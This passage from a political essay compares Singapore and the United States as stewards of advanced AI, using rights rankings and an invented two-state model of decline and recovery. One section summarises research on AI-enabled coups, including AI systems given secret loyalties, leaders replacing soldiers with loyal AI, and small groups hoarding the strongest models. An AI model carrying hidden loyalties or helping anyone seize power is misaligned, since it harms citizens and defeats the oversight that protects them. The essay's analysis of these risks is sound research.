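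Even with political rights left out and physical integrity and civil liberties weighted equally, Singapore still needs a lead of 0.35 on physical integrity to match the United States. Its low imprisonment rate and restrained police might justify a modest lead, but hangings, mandatory caning and detention without trial count against it.

Singapore therefore does better than the United States if "protecting rights" means administering the law well, or if safety from the state's violence matters much more than anything else. On most ordinary lists of rights it does worse, even when the right to vote is left out, which makes the rights-based argument stronger than its critics usually allow.

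A defender of the argument still needs a reply for the case in which the autocracy has the better record. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a sensible person could put two thirds on not being shot, tortured or locked up. The Philippines under Duterte would have scored worse than Singapore on many weightings, and the United States might too in five years.

### Four replies

The quickest reply is to count political rights, such as Americans' right to vote out a president, and to give them heavy weight. But only about 4% of the world's people are American. When the United States is the steward and its AI reads a Kenyan farmer's messages, Americans' right to vote helps him only if they, or the judges and legislators they put in office, restrain their government abroad, and their record of doing so is mixed. The reply therefore protects the conclusion by giving the most weight to a right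 that most of the people affected do not have.

Another reply is to judge states by their type of regime rather than by their individual records. This makes sense because if a good record were enough to qualify a state as a steward, every autocrat would claim one, and some could cite rankings as support. Hong Kong ranked 24th for the rule of law after its largest opposition newspaper had closed, and the United Arab Emirates ranked 37th while its best-known human rights activist was in solitary confinement. Competitive elections are harder to fake. Laws set a minimum voting age for similar reasons, even though some 15-year-olds understand politics better than some adults.

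A voting age makes sense because nobody can examine millions of teenagers one by one. But there are only two or three candidates for AI steward, and people know a great deal about each of them, so ignoring that knowledge for the sake of a simple rule about regime type could be a serious mistake. The rule may also exclude the United States, the country its defenders want, because the studies of repression found a reliable benefit only in full democracies and V-Dem no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy. Amodei himself considers more than regime type. He advises caution about very large data centres in countries where "institutional safeguards and rule-of-law protections are less well-established", and applying that test means looking at each country.

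A third possibility is to accept the conclusion. Someone who cares only about rights and thinks Singapore protects them better should say that Singapore would be the better steward if it had the laboratories. This is consistent, and a little less shocking than it sounds, because by the same reasoning several democracies would be better stewards than Singapore. Singapore came 14th in the World Justice Project's 2026 index, according to Lum. LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reports that New Zealand came seventh and Australia 12th, while Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, fell to 18th.

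One drawback of relying on Singapore is having to trust a government that can detain people without trial and hangs drug couriers. Even a perfect record would leave a second problem, because Singapore built its record as a small state that needed foreign capital, foreign skills and the goodwill of larger countries. If it controlled the world's most advanced AI, it would depend much less on investors, who would depend more on it. Its past behaviour is therefore evidence of how it governs with less power than it would then have. The same problem applies to the United States, but less so, because it has been powerful for a long time and people have seen how it behaves.

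The most promising reply is to judge states by how well they can be expected to protect rights in future. On this view, the United States could be the better choice even if Singapore has the better record, because American voters and courts can correct a bad government. But this makes the conclusion less certain, since it now depends on a forecast of how often each country's protections will fail and how quickly they will recover, and that forecast could favor Singapore.

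### An invented pair of states

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two imaginary countries. None of these numbers measures Singapore or the United States.

Both countries start in a good year. The autocracy protects rights at a level of 0.85 in good years and 0.30 in bad ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each year it has a 4% chance of switching from good to bad, or from bad to good. The democracy scores 0.75 in good years and 0.45 in bad ones. It also has a 4% chance of declining each year, but a 12% chance of recovering once it has declined, so its bad spells last about eight years on average, compared with 25 for the autocracy.

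After one year, the autocracy's expected level is 0.96 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.828. The democracy's is 0.96 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.45, or 0.738. Repeating the calculation gives these expected levels:

| Year | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.694 | 0.688 |
| 11 | 0.685 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.677 |
| Long run | 0.575 | 0.675 |

The autocracy leads until about year 11. In the long run it spends half its time in the good state and half in the bad state, so its average is 0.575, halfway between 0.85 and 0.30. The democracy spends three quarters of its time in the good state.

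The democracy takes longer to come out ahead when measured by the total over the whole period rather than the level at the end, because it does not make up the autocracy's early surplus until the 26th year. So even if two people agree on every fact, the one choosing a steward for a decade should choose the autocracy, and the one choosing for a century should choose the democracy.

The result depends mostly on the democracy's recovery rate. If it recovered only as often as the autocracy, at 4% a year, its long-run average would drop to 0.60 and the autocracy would lead for 19 years. The 4% and 12% in the example are guesses, though there is some evidence that countries recover quite often. Marina Nord and other V-Dem researchers studied every episode since 1900 in which a country became less democratic, and found that about half ended in a turn back towards democracy, rising to nearly three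 quarters in the past 30 years. But they included countries that were already autocracies, and they measured democracy, which is not quite the same as the protection of rights.

Suppose that in year 0 advanced AI gives both governments complete control, and that neither country ever changes state again. The autocracy stays at 0.85 and the democracy at 0.75. The comparison then depends only on today's record, and the democracy's ability to recover adds nothing because the democracy never has to use it. If the freeze came in year 5 instead, the autocracy would still be the better bet, but if it came in year 20, the democracy would be.

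Suppose instead that AI prevents recovery but not decline. Each country still has a 4% chance every year of entering the bad state, and now it stays there. The autocracy leads for about 12 years, but both countries eventually enter the bad state, the autocracy at 0.30 and the democracy at 0.45.

### Whether AI would freeze the good or only the bad

The choice between Singapore and the United States as AI stewards depends on how people lose rights and how they get them back. One person or one committee can start a decline. In Mughal India it began when Aurangzeb won a war against his brothers, and in Hong Kong when a committee in Beijing passed the 2020 national security law. Surveillance and drones would not have prevented either decline, because the emperor and the committee would have controlled them.

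Recovering from an abuse of power usually requires many people to refuse to cooperate. The crowds in South Korea in 1987 were too big to arrest, and in December 2024 the soldiers whom President Yoon sent to the National Assembly were slow to use force. Eight years after the Philippine drug war began, a retired police colonel told Congress how its cash rewards worked. A government that used AI to read everyone's messages could find protest organisers before a crowd gathered. Replacing soldiers and police with drones would remove people who might hesitate to use force or later testify about abuses.

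Older technology has already had some effect of this kind. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protest. The finding is little guide to how a national uprising would go, because the unrest was mostly local and facial recognition is crude compared with what Amodei describes. But it comes from real cities, and such evidence is rare in this debate.

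*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, applies the same reasoning to democracies. Today, anyone seizing power needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A head of state could replace many of them with AI systems loyal only to him. Developers could also give the systems secret loyalties, or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself. All three would make decline more likely, as well as making recovery harder. If the invented democracy's yearly chance of decline doubled to 8%, with no recovery in either country, the autocracy would lead for about 27 years.

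However, the risk might rise in Singapore as well as in the United States. Besley and Kudamatsu argued that successful autocracies often depend on insiders who can remove a bad leader. A Singaporean prime minister with an obedient AI civil service would have less to fear from his own party and could end up ruling alone.

Governments could stop listening to their people without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve their people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does most of the work, a government can collect its revenue from the companies that own the machines. Elections might continue, but workers could no longer put pressure on anyone by striking. This is a serious worry for both countries, because it would weaken American voters as well as the foreign investors and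 skilled migrants on whom the Singaporean government's restraint partly depends.

The case for a complete freeze is that AI might protect good institutions as well as bad ones. William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could enforce a constitution or a treaty for an extremely long time, because it would not die, forget or change its goals. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. If every police drone in a country refused illegal orders, a would-be dictator would find it harder to seize power than he does now.

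Someone with power would have to set up a law-abiding AI and be willing to lose some of that power. A ruler who controls the training can also retrain the system. In Singapore, such an AI would do little to restrain a government that can change the law as quickly as it did over detention in 1989, because the AI would obey the new law too.

AI could also make recovery easier. In 2024, Amodei imagined that everyone might carry an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, one of the activists who brought down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that dictators would be unable to block it. He thought this might happen if democracies controlled the most powerful AI and provided it to people elsewhere. This would require the dissidents' foreign suppliers to have stronger AI than the dissidents' own government. It could therefore help people in a small autocracy, but not the citizens of the steward itself,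 whose government would have the strongest AI. In the 2026 essay, Amodei is more pessimistic and warns that people without powerful AI of their own would find an AI-equipped government very difficult to overthrow.

AI seems more likely to prevent recovery than to prevent decline. A government can block recovery simply by using AI in its own interest, whereas preventing decline would take deliberate and well-protected limits on the people in charge. This judgement concerns systems that do not fully exist yet, and the writers who have thought hardest about it disagree about how likely any lasting entrenchment is.

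If the judgement is right, the democracy in the invented example loses its main advantage. It overtook the autocracy because it recovered three times as often. Without recovery, it comes out ahead only because its bad years are milder, and AI might change that too. If automated repression made its bad years as bad as the autocracy's, at 0.30, the democracy would be behind every year, though the gap would shrink as both declined. People who defend American leadership by saying that voters can correct their government's mistakes are assuming that AI will leave voters able to do so.

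Amodei accepts much of this. He wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and to make sure a handful of people can never command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He points out that existing American law may not be enough. The government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. This used to be pointless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal. He would support new legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

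An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then the approval of 38 states. That makes it very hard to pass, but equally hard for a later president to remove. An ordinary law would be easier to pass, but a later Congress could repeal it. In Singapore, the ruling party could add the same ban to the constitution within weeks and remove it just as quickly.
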